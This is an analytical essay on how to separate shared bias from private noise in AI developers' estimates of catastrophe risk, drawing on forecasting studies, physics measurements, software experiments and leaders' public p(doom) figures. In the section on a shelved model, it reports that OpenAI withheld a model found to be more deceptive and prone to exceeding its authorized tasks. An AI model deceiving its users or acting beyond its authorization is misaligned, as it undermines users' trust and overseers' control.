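With a single event, even the outcome doesn't separate bias from noise. Suppose a group of forecasters gives an event a 30% chance on average and the event happens. The forecasters may give probabilities that are too low in general, they may have misread this particular event, or a 30% chance may have come up. Only the general tendency is bias as Satopää and colleagues define it. In their work on combining forecasts, they add that bias is relative to how often such events happen, which nobody can estimate without outcomes. A single round of forecasts can still set a lower bound on noise if the disagreement is extreme, because sound reasoning from different facts can produce only so much disagreement.

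Many events are still not enough without an assumption about the forecasters. Imagine someone who knows exactly how biased and noisy their own reading of the evidence is. A rational person would correct for both before reporting a probability. In the notation of Satopää and colleagues, a forecaster with information γ and noise δ would then report the same probabilities as an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with information

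γ²/(γ + δ)

Satopää and colleagues chose γ = 0.2 and δ = 1 to resemble untrained forecasters, and with these values this comes to 0.033. No amount of data could distinguish a noisy forecaster who corrects perfectly for the noise from a noiseless one who knows very little. Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, and so treat their own reading of the evidence as sound.

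They consider this more plausible when the forecasters are graded with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for an honest report. Forecasters trying to score well would already have removed any error they knew about. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that adds a safety margin because it distrusts its own tests. The procedure then measures the error that remains after the margin, which is also the error that affects the decision.

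The method needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 75 forecasters per group, the estimates became steadily more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200. The real comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, but the estimated bias of untrained individuals was still imprecise, at 0.46 on the probit scale with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.65. The positive bias means that they overestimated the chance of change. This result applies only to forecasts of change from the status quo, the kind of event the tournament asked about.

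### Physical constants that agreed and were wrong

Physics has long records of this kind because better instruments eventually show how wrong earlier measurements were. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of their 1986 study, recount two cases. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Any other experiment that used the same value in the same way would have repeated the error. The second case is a quantity in particle physics that measures how far nature violates a certain symmetry. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate ones consistently differ from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in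 the experimental procedures explains the gap.

Past measurements of the speed of light let us compare spread with shared error directly. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) lists four published between 1935 and 1941: 299,774, 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776 kilometers per second. Their average is 299,773 and their standard deviation is about 2.4. In 1957 an international body adopted a value of 299,792.5. Measured against that value, the shared error was about 19.5 kilometers per second, eight times the spread.

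The four results also agreed better than they should have. Their stated uncertainties ranged from 6 to 15, so independent errors of that size would have produced a spread of about 12. The physicist Raymond Birge, who had recommended a value close to theirs, noticed the same thing in a set of eight results, which six investigators had obtained by four methods. Those results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. Birge thought that an investigator keeps looking for sources of error until the result comes close to the accepted value, and then stops. In the model's terms, each investigator removed private errors that moved the result away from the accepted value and kept those that moved it closer.

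An analyst can look for this sign without knowing the true value. If five developers' estimates lie much closer together than their stated margins allow, their errors are probably not independent. The developers might instead be overstating their margins, a possibility that Bailey (2016) raises for physicists in *Not Normal*. A spread that matches the margins doesn't rule out shared bias, because a gap common to everyone's methods shifts all the estimates without bringing them closer together.

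Bailey examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Physics measurements were more likely to agree if they were published close together in time, which Bailey attributes to shared expectations or common methods. Medical results showed no such pattern. Bailey also studied laboratories that measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Their results differed by more than five combined standard uncertainties in 12% of comparisons, versus 2.4% in particle physics. If errors were normally distributed, fewer than one in a million comparisons would differ by that much. Particle physicists may have disagreed less often partly because they knew the expected answer, though the fields differ in other ways. Bailey compared measurements with each other instead of with a true value, so any error common to both cancels, and the real errors could be larger.

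Physicists now use blinding to stop results from drifting towards an expected value. In a recent measurement of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider secretly changed the rate of the experiment's clock. Six groups analyzed the data with further secret shifts added, and nobody removed the shifts until every group had finalized its result. AI developers could do something similar by giving their estimates to a third party before seeing anyone else's. This would stop them from copying each other, but it would not remove an error they all make because they lack the same test.

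The cases from physics show that shared error can be many times larger than the spread of the estimates, even among skilled people who use different methods and report their uncertainties. But these cases are famous because the measurements were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often close agreement is misleading.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Physicists read one another's papers, so imitation may explain much of their shared error. An experiment with programmers who worked separately tested whether errors coincide without imitation. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer most versions give. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Two earlier experiments relied on this independence and counted an output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they could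 have missed any error the versions shared.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification, under instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

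Six of the versions never failed, and the worst gave the right result more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates in the paper would predict about 127. The excess is proportionally larger for three or more versions, which failed together on 704 inputs, where independence predicts fewer than one. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

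About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others.

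Knight and Leveson offer two explanations that could apply to AI developers. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the programmers named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Alternatively, testing may be most likely to catch unusual mistakes, which would leave the common ones behind. If the second explanation is right, a field that tests its systems more thoroughly will reduce σ faster than B, and the correlation between its remaining errors will rise.

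Critics challenged the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some supporters of N-version programming had described their work inaccurately. They had studied only one small program and did not know whether the finding extended to others. They said that N-version programming might still work with more versions than the theory of independent failures requires. The question has become practical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models make extra versions cheap and people have started to experiment with them. Kohli's nine AI judges made correlated errors, which is a reason to doubt that such versions would fail independently.

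### Where the procedure goes wrong for AI

Nobody can check estimates of a catastrophe's probability with a million tests against a trusted answer, as Knight and Leveson did for software. Suppose that developers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the correct figure is 3%. Ten years without one would have a probability of 90% at the developers' figure and 74% at the correct figure, so that record would favor the developers' estimate by a factor of only 1.2. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against their estimate, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. Engineers of safety-critical software face a similar limit. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures at the very low failure rates that such software requires.

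An analyst must therefore use stand-in questions, such as how often testers will break a model's safeguards or how many serious incidents will occur in a year. Bias on these questions may not carry over to catastrophes. Suppose both kinds of bias average zero across fields with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A measured bias of 0.8 on the stand-ins then predicts a bias of 0.4 on catastrophes, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so even the sign is in doubt. The correlation of 0.5 is also a guess that no one can check until questions about catastrophes resolve. Developers can learn from feedback on questions that resolve quickly, so their bias could be smaller there than on questions that never resolve.

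The answers need to come from a source that doesn't share the developers' blind spots. If the developers' own tests supply both the estimates and the answers, a danger that those tests miss is absent from both, and the measured error is zero however large B is.

With only about five developers, some estimates stay poor however many questions there are. The spread of the developers' lasting leanings, the a_i in the extended model, is estimated from just five values. If the leanings are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and more questions can't make it narrower than that. How well shared error can be estimated depends on the number of truly separate questions. In the geopolitical tournament, whose topics ranged from bond yields to Ebola, the average correlation between forecasts of two different events was 0.12. Forty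 questions about the same four AI models would probably be much more closely linked, and might be little more useful for estimating B than four questions.

A short record may also miss a hidden danger like the one described earlier, which misled the whole field in one decision out of ten. A record of four independent questions has a 66% chance of containing no such case, compared with about 1.5% for a record of forty. Cooke found that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, so an average can look stable until one enormous error moves it.

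Finally, developers' public estimates may differ from their private beliefs. If every company understates the log-odds of danger by 0.5 in public, the measured average bias rises by 0.5 even if their private beliefs are perfect. If the slant varies between companies, it inflates σ instead. The direction is hard to guess, since a company might play down a risk to reassure customers or play it up to seem responsible. A company's executives and safety staff may also disagree, and the relevant estimate for the model is the one that determines whether the step goes ahead. A third party could collect these estimates in confidence and grade them with a proper scoring rule. But the grades would matter little to a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release, and its estimate of a catastrophe that has not happened could not be graded.

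## How far AI developers differ in what they estimate and what they do

There is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check developers' estimates. The only public evidence is a handful of remarks by company leaders about the chance of disaster, known in the field as "p(doom)", and the companies' decisions about what to release or hold back.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk from AI at 10% to 25% and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI puts it at 10% to 20%, according to Shontell (2026) in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, whereas Musk's is for the end of humanity. In 2025 Amodei spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk did not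 dispute that the chance was still 10% to 20%, according to 赵's Chinese account of the conversation, *马斯克最新访谈*. In his latest remark, in a December 1 interview with the American magazine Tablet, he said only that the chance of runaway AI destroying humanity is more than zero, according to 新浪网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" and declined to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He added that anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Almost any estimate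 would be compatible with the position of Demis Hassabis, the company's cofounder and chair, who called in October for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | 10–25% | Catastrophe, or things going "really, really badly" | −2.2 to −1.1 |
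| Musk (SpaceXAI) | 10–20% | End of humanity | −2.2 to −1.4 |
| Altman (OpenAI) | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | Unknown |
| Ibrahim (Google DeepMind) | "Not zero" | AI wipes out humanity | Unknown |

These statements cover four of the five largest developers and none in China, so they could easily leave out the most optimistic company able to act, whose estimate determines the outcome under the naive rule.

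### What so few figures can bear

The spread in developers' estimates depends mostly on what Altman means by "very low", because Amodei's and Musk's estimates hardly differ. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint of Amodei's range corresponds to about 16% and the midpoint of Musk's to about 14%. These midpoints are 0.14 apart in log-odds, much less than the width of either range (1.1 for Amodei and 0.8 for Musk).

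| If "very low" means | Log-odds | Standard deviation of the three leaders' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 3.0 |

All three readings of the phrase seem reasonable, and they give values of σ that differ by a factor of four. Even with an exact figure from Altman, σ would remain very uncertain, because with only three values from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

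The figures may not be comparable either. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, warns that definitions of doom, time horizons and conditions vary between estimates. These differences can be as large as the disagreements they obscure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within one decade. If the risk were spread evenly over time, 10% in thirty years would be about 3.5% in ten. Two people who both say "10%", one over thirty years and the other over ten, can therefore differ by 1.1 in log-odds, the full width of Amodei's range.

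The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Someone might think there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI and a 25% chance that such a loss would kill everyone. That person's p(doom) is 20% if "doom" means losing control and 5% if it means extinction. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore report estimates that differ by 1.6 in log-odds.

Some estimates are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. This sounds far more pessimistic than Altman's "very low", but Altman may expect the alignment work to come first. If the two do disagree, opinions within OpenAI could vary as much as opinions between companies.

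It is also unclear how much thought went into each estimate. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own figure too. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty. Hinton and Musk have given the same range, and Amodei's also starts at 10%. They may have reached that figure independently, but they may also have chosen it because it is a round number that sounds serious without sounding hopeless, or because people in the field have been repeating one another's figures for years. Agreement for those reasons would be weak evidence that σ is small.

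The biggest problem is that p(doom) is the chance of catastrophe once everyone has acted, whereas V is the value of a particular step. A developer could put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still believe that its next release adds almost nothing to the danger. At most, these figures show that the heads of two leading companies consider the technology very dangerous and that a third is much less worried or defines the danger more narrowly.

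### Panels of people near the field

Larger surveys have used more carefully worded questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts, among them highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. On many questions each expert gave a range as well as a central forecast, so the researchers could compare how unsure the experts were with how much they disagreed. Disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up the rest.

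It would be a mistake to read this as 51% private noise and 49% shared bias. The second figure is the doubt that experts admit to, and a shared bias is an error that they may not suspect. The split does reveal something about shared error, though. Write m_i for expert i's central forecast, m̄ for the average of these forecasts and y for the eventual outcome. Then

average of (m_i − y)² = average of (m_i − m̄)² + (m̄ − y)²

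The first term on the right is the experts' disagreement, and the second is the error of the group's average, including bad luck that affects everyone. If experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, their stated uncertainty should match the left side. But if the panel's shares are variances in the usual sense, stated uncertainty is only about as large as the first term. In that case, the typical expert has allowed for being wrong by as much as the experts differ from one another, but not for an error they all make. If the shared error were as large as the disagreement, the experts would need to double their stated variance.

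The disagreement is also large in absolute terms. The panel forecast what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts expected more than 50%, and another quarter expected less than 10%. Those two cutoffs are 2.2 apart in log-odds, so if the forecasts are normally distributed on that scale, their standard deviation is at least 1.6.

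Few members of this panel could order the release of a frontier model, and the panel was asked about progress and adoption, not catastrophe. Murphy and colleagues also report that leaders of frontier labs predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while most of the panel rejected such short timelines. Forecasts were similar across computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. On this question the lab leaders seem to cluster away from the panel's center, so the spread within the panel is a poor guide to the spread among them.

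In a survey from February 2026, taken before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. In log-odds, the middle half spans 1.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3. Part of that spread again comes from the question's wording, since some respondents would not count a future run by AIs as disempowerment if it preserved human values.

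These respondents aren't a sample of developers either. People mostly attend such a summit because they already think the risk is high, which raises the average and probably narrows the spread. If only the more worried half of a normally distributed population attended, the standard deviation among them would be 60% of the population's. Developers are selected in the opposite direction, because someone who thought building frontier AI was plainly wrong would be unlikely to run a company that does it.

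Both groups still disagree more widely than the base case of σ = 1 would imply if its unit were one point of log-odds. Armstrong gives a reason to expect wide disagreement about tail risks, which are small chances of extremely harmful outcomes. Such disasters are rare, so there is little data about them and people's conclusions depend heavily on their models. Actors therefore reach very different views, which makes the curse worse.

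Armstrong thinks institutions often limit the harm from the curse, even when individuals reason badly. For example, a researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on. The later stages of drug development exist partly to catch dangers, so the researcher's overoptimism does little harm. He singles out future AI as new, under-regulated and carrying a tail risk, so its developers can't count on such later checks and need to be more careful themselves.

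Armstrong's argument about tail risks is a good reason to expect large errors, but whether those errors are private depends on whether developers use different models. Suppose one model of the danger gives a risk of 1% and another gives 20%, a gap of 3.2 in log-odds. If each developer chooses its own model, the estimates scatter. If all of them adopt the first model and the second is right, their estimates agree closely but share a very large bias. Armstrong's own example, research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, hints at this problem. When challenged, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Researchers who check their field's work this way may disagree less than they should, given how little they know.

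### What the number of developers who proceed can reveal

Developers' conduct might seem more informative than vague numbers, because a developer that follows the naive rule reveals the sign of its estimate by acting or holding back. The next table gives the chance of each possible number of developers favoring a step when σ = 1.

| Developers in favor | V = −1, B = 0 | V = −1, B = 1.5 | V = 0.5, B = 0 |
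| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 39.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

If errors come only from private noise, as in the first case, a wrongful go-ahead usually results from one outlier. Only one developer favors the step in 69% of wrongful go-aheads, and one or two do in 95%. All five developers proceeding would be very strong evidence against this explanation, because that outcome is roughly 1,600 times as likely in either of the other two cases.

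But an observer can't use the table to distinguish a harmful step that the whole field overrates by 1.5 from a good step that the field judges without bias, because V + B is the same in both cases. An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely at first should still think so after watching a hundred such decisions.

Conduct does put a lower limit on V + B, because if the sum were 0.12 or less, all five would proceed at most 5% of the time. Someone who is convinced on other grounds that V = −1, and who sees all five proceed, can therefore infer a shared bias of at least about 1.1. Someone equally convinced that developers are unbiased can infer from the same conduct that the step is a good one. Both inferences are valid, so the same conduct can make two people more confident of opposite conclusions.

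Developers can also watch one another, so their choices aren't simultaneous. In the base case, if one developer wrongly released a dangerous system, the other four might then release theirs because holding back would no longer prevent anything. If they always did so, all five would proceed 57.8% of the time, even with no shared bias. To distinguish this from a shared mistake, an observer would have to know who released first and what the others had been planning until then.

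All five of the largest developers are building frontier models, including two led by people who put the danger at 10% or more, Amodei and Musk. If the developers' actions depended only on their estimates of the danger, one would expect the builders to be the people who think it is small. This makes it hard to explain frontier development as the act of an outlier who has misjudged the risk. It is weaker evidence about particular releases, where a company's opinion of one model may matter much more than its leader's opinion of AI in general.

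### Reasons for proceeding that are not errors

A developer may also go ahead for reasons other than misjudging V. In the model, such a reason lowers the threshold T_i that the developer's estimate has to exceed. If the step is harmful (V = −1), there is no shared bias, and every developer has a threshold of −1.5, the chance that all five proceed is again 15.8%.

Money is the obvious reason for AI developers to build fast. Axios reports that shareholders and investors are pressing the leading companies to do so, and that plans to sell shares to the public could add to the pressure. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. He also said that OpenAI's public offering would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and won't take place until 2027. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*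 (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. A promise to defy investors is weak evidence until someone has to keep it. Delaying a public offering is somewhat better evidence because it costs more, although companies delay offerings for many reasons.

Commercial motives can distort what developers say as well as what they do, and an outsider can't assume that a company with something to sell will understate the danger. When Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, some people took it for marketing by a company weeks away from an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios points out that influential figures in AI have held similar views for years, which counts against that interpretation.

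A developer can believe that others will build the technology anyway while caring only about the common good. In October 2026 Musk said that no individual can halt the global race, so the choice is between watching and taking part, and that a participant may be able to steer the technology, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 21% if a developer stays out and 20% if it takes part. If the other effects of its choice are small, taking part is right even if a 20% risk is intolerable, so a developer can consistently have a high p(doom) and decide to build.

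The argument has two weaknesses. First, a developer may justify taking part by saying that it is safer than its average rival, but the five can't all be right about that, and an outsider may not know who is wrong. Second, the belief can be self-fulfilling. Five developers who all correctly judge a step to be harmful may all take it because each expects the others to. Pooling estimates or correcting a bias wouldn't help, because none of them has misjudged the step. They would need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep.

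Developers may also differ in how much risk they accept. The Economist's interviewer asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, and he said yes. His answer about stopping AI is more revealing, because a rocket passenger mainly risks his own life. Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a halt to AI development. In the interview, he said that even if a stop button existed, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely outcome is amazing abundance for everyone, according to АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026), a Russian account of the interview.

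The imaginary button would stop everyone, so Musk's answer can't depend on what rivals would do. It implies he thinks the technology is worth its risks. At a 20% risk, that is correct only if catastrophe is less than four times as bad as the gain is good. At 10%, the limit is nine times. If catastrophe were 50 times as bad, V would be about −1.7 at a 10% risk and −2.5 at 20%. His reason for not pressing the button, that abundance is the most likely outcome, doesn't depend on this ratio. It would be true at any risk below one half, no matter how bad the alternative was.

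AI leaders' policies don't match their estimates of the risk well. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that Musk considers it pointless to try to stop or slow superintelligence. Amodei, whose p(doom) is almost the same, said in September 2026 that "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Eight months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had called humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". Altman, who thinks extinction very unlikely, told Shontell about a possible pact with other companies to slow down while safety work catches up. Three people's public remarks are limited evidence, but they suggest that beliefs about rivals and about the stakes explain at least as much of what developers do as differences in their risk estimates do.

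### A shelved model and a dropped commitment

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

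On the simplest reading, OpenAI held back this release because its estimate fell below its threshold. If so, commercial pressure had not pushed the threshold so low that any model would pass. But self-interest could also have favored the decision, since customers may not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision perhaps caused a delay of weeks.

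The episode provides little evidence about shared bias. OpenAI reacted to a fault it had found in testing, but the shared errors to worry about are those that no developer's tests would find. The episode is also not a clean example of one cautious developer among several, because only OpenAI could release that model. Its rivals were deciding about their own systems, with different test results and possibly different true values.

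In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, which The Next Web covered in November, cited this among their complaints. In the model, a lower threshold explains the decision better than a rise in the company's estimate X_i. A rise would mean that Anthropic had come to think the danger smaller, which fits poorly with Amodei's call to slow down seven months later. The threshold could have fallen because of commercial pressure or a belief that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Either cause would lead to the same decision, and critics and defenders of the company can each point to it.

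Developers with different motives would likely respond differently to a credible agreement. A developer that builds only because others will would likely welcome a pact that reliably stops everyone. One that mainly wants the profits would likely resist it or look for exceptions, unless it expects the pact to protect its lead. A developer that believes building is good for the world would likely resist too, but its resistance would not show whether that belief is correct or comes from a bias it shares with the rest of the field.

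According to 赵, Musk wants the leading companies to discuss safety every week or two and examine one another's models, because he thinks government officials lack the technical background to judge whether a model is fit for release. These reviews would produce better data if each company wrote down its verdict on a rival's model before hearing the others. Five developers would then be estimating the same V, which they don't usually do. The spread of their answers would measure σ directly, although differences in access and the temptation to mark down a competitor would also affect it.

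## What forecasts and tests show about errors the whole field shares

If developers reviewed one another's models, they would still miss a mistake that all of them had made. Knowing the right answers about AI catastrophes would expose it, but nobody knows them. Many forecasts of AI capabilities, however, can be checked against what happened. Most of the forecasters don't run AI companies, but their records can still show whether informed people tend to make the same errors about AI, how large those errors are, and in which direction they go.

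### Progress that came sooner than expected

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on hard tests, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

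| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underrated AI progress on all four questions. How surprising that is depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 500 using the experts' probabilities and one in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models probably raised all four results. If the outcomes were completely linked, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest probability in each column, which is 8.6% for the experts and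 2.3% for the superforecasters. The table is therefore fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters shared an error about AI, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

Across the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This large gain is what the model predicts when private noise is large. But taking the median doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, as the tournament's questions on climate technology show. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

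Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. In the model's terms, the shared error varied by subject, so an average over all subjects might be near zero and useless for correcting the next forecast about AI. A trend line is a more practical check because it doesn't depend on what forecasters believe. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and there was no sign that the medians did either.

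More recent forecasts about AI have erred in the same direction. In 2025 the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI.

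The 60% forecast was worse than it looks, because the event came 14 years before the deadline. If the yearly chance were constant, a forecast of 60% by the end of 2040 would imply only about 8% by November 2026. An expert's forecast of 81% would imply about 14%, and one of 30% about 3%. Most experts presumably thought a solution would become more likely as AI improved, which would make their implied chances for 2026 even lower. This is a single event, and it attracts attention partly because it was a surprise, so it adds only a little to the tournament's evidence.

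In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The three groups had very different expertise, yet their medians were within half an hour of each other, and with more than seven months of the year left, AI had already made nearly all the progress they expected.

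Leaders of frontier labs expected human-level AI much sooner than the panel did, and the surprises since then have been in the direction they expected. It would be wrong to conclude that AI developers underrate progress just because the outside experts and forecasters whom a developer or regulator might consult have done so.

Biologists made a similar mistake about a capability obviously linked to danger. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute asked respondents when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed virology experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median answer was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had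 done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

### A laboratory trial where forecasters erred the other way

A model that does well on a written test may not help someone in a laboratory. In mid-2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with the materials provided but little instruction. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus in human cells. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

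In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. The difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted. The last column gives the error of each median forecast in log-odds, with negative numbers meaning that forecasters overrated the danger.

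| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI | Error with AI (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | −1.2 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | −1.9 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | −2.5 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists, so all three groups erred in the same direction. Chance in the trial can't explain this, because every group's median was above the 95% interval for the success rate with AI, which was roughly 1% to 13%, based on about four successes among 77 people. About a third of the overall error had nothing to do with AI, because forecasters also overestimated what novices could do with only the internet. The virologists were the least accurate group even though they knew the work best, but there were only 17 of them, so the comparison is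 rough.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak were now notably closer together. They also agreed closely on what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026. The median prediction for the group with AI was 7%, and the middle half ran from 6% to 7.5%.

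That agreement may be too close. The spread of the middle half of the predictions for 2026 implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the trial's result has a sampling error of about 0.5 because it rests on about four successes. If everyone now starts from 5.2% and the true rate was 10%, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Learning the result corrected a large shared error but introduced a smaller one, the trial's chance error. Parry and colleagues revealed the result and the other forecasts together, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from evidence and how much from people moving toward one another.

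### From what AI can do to how dangerous it is

The virology test and the laboratory trial concern AI models from about the same period, but the test suggests that experts underrated AI and the trial suggests that they overrated it. A developer that used one of them to measure its field's bias would get the direction of that bias wrong if the other was closer to the real danger. The trial seems closer, since making a virus takes laboratory work. But its participants were novices with eight weeks, and a more skilled person might get more help from the same model.

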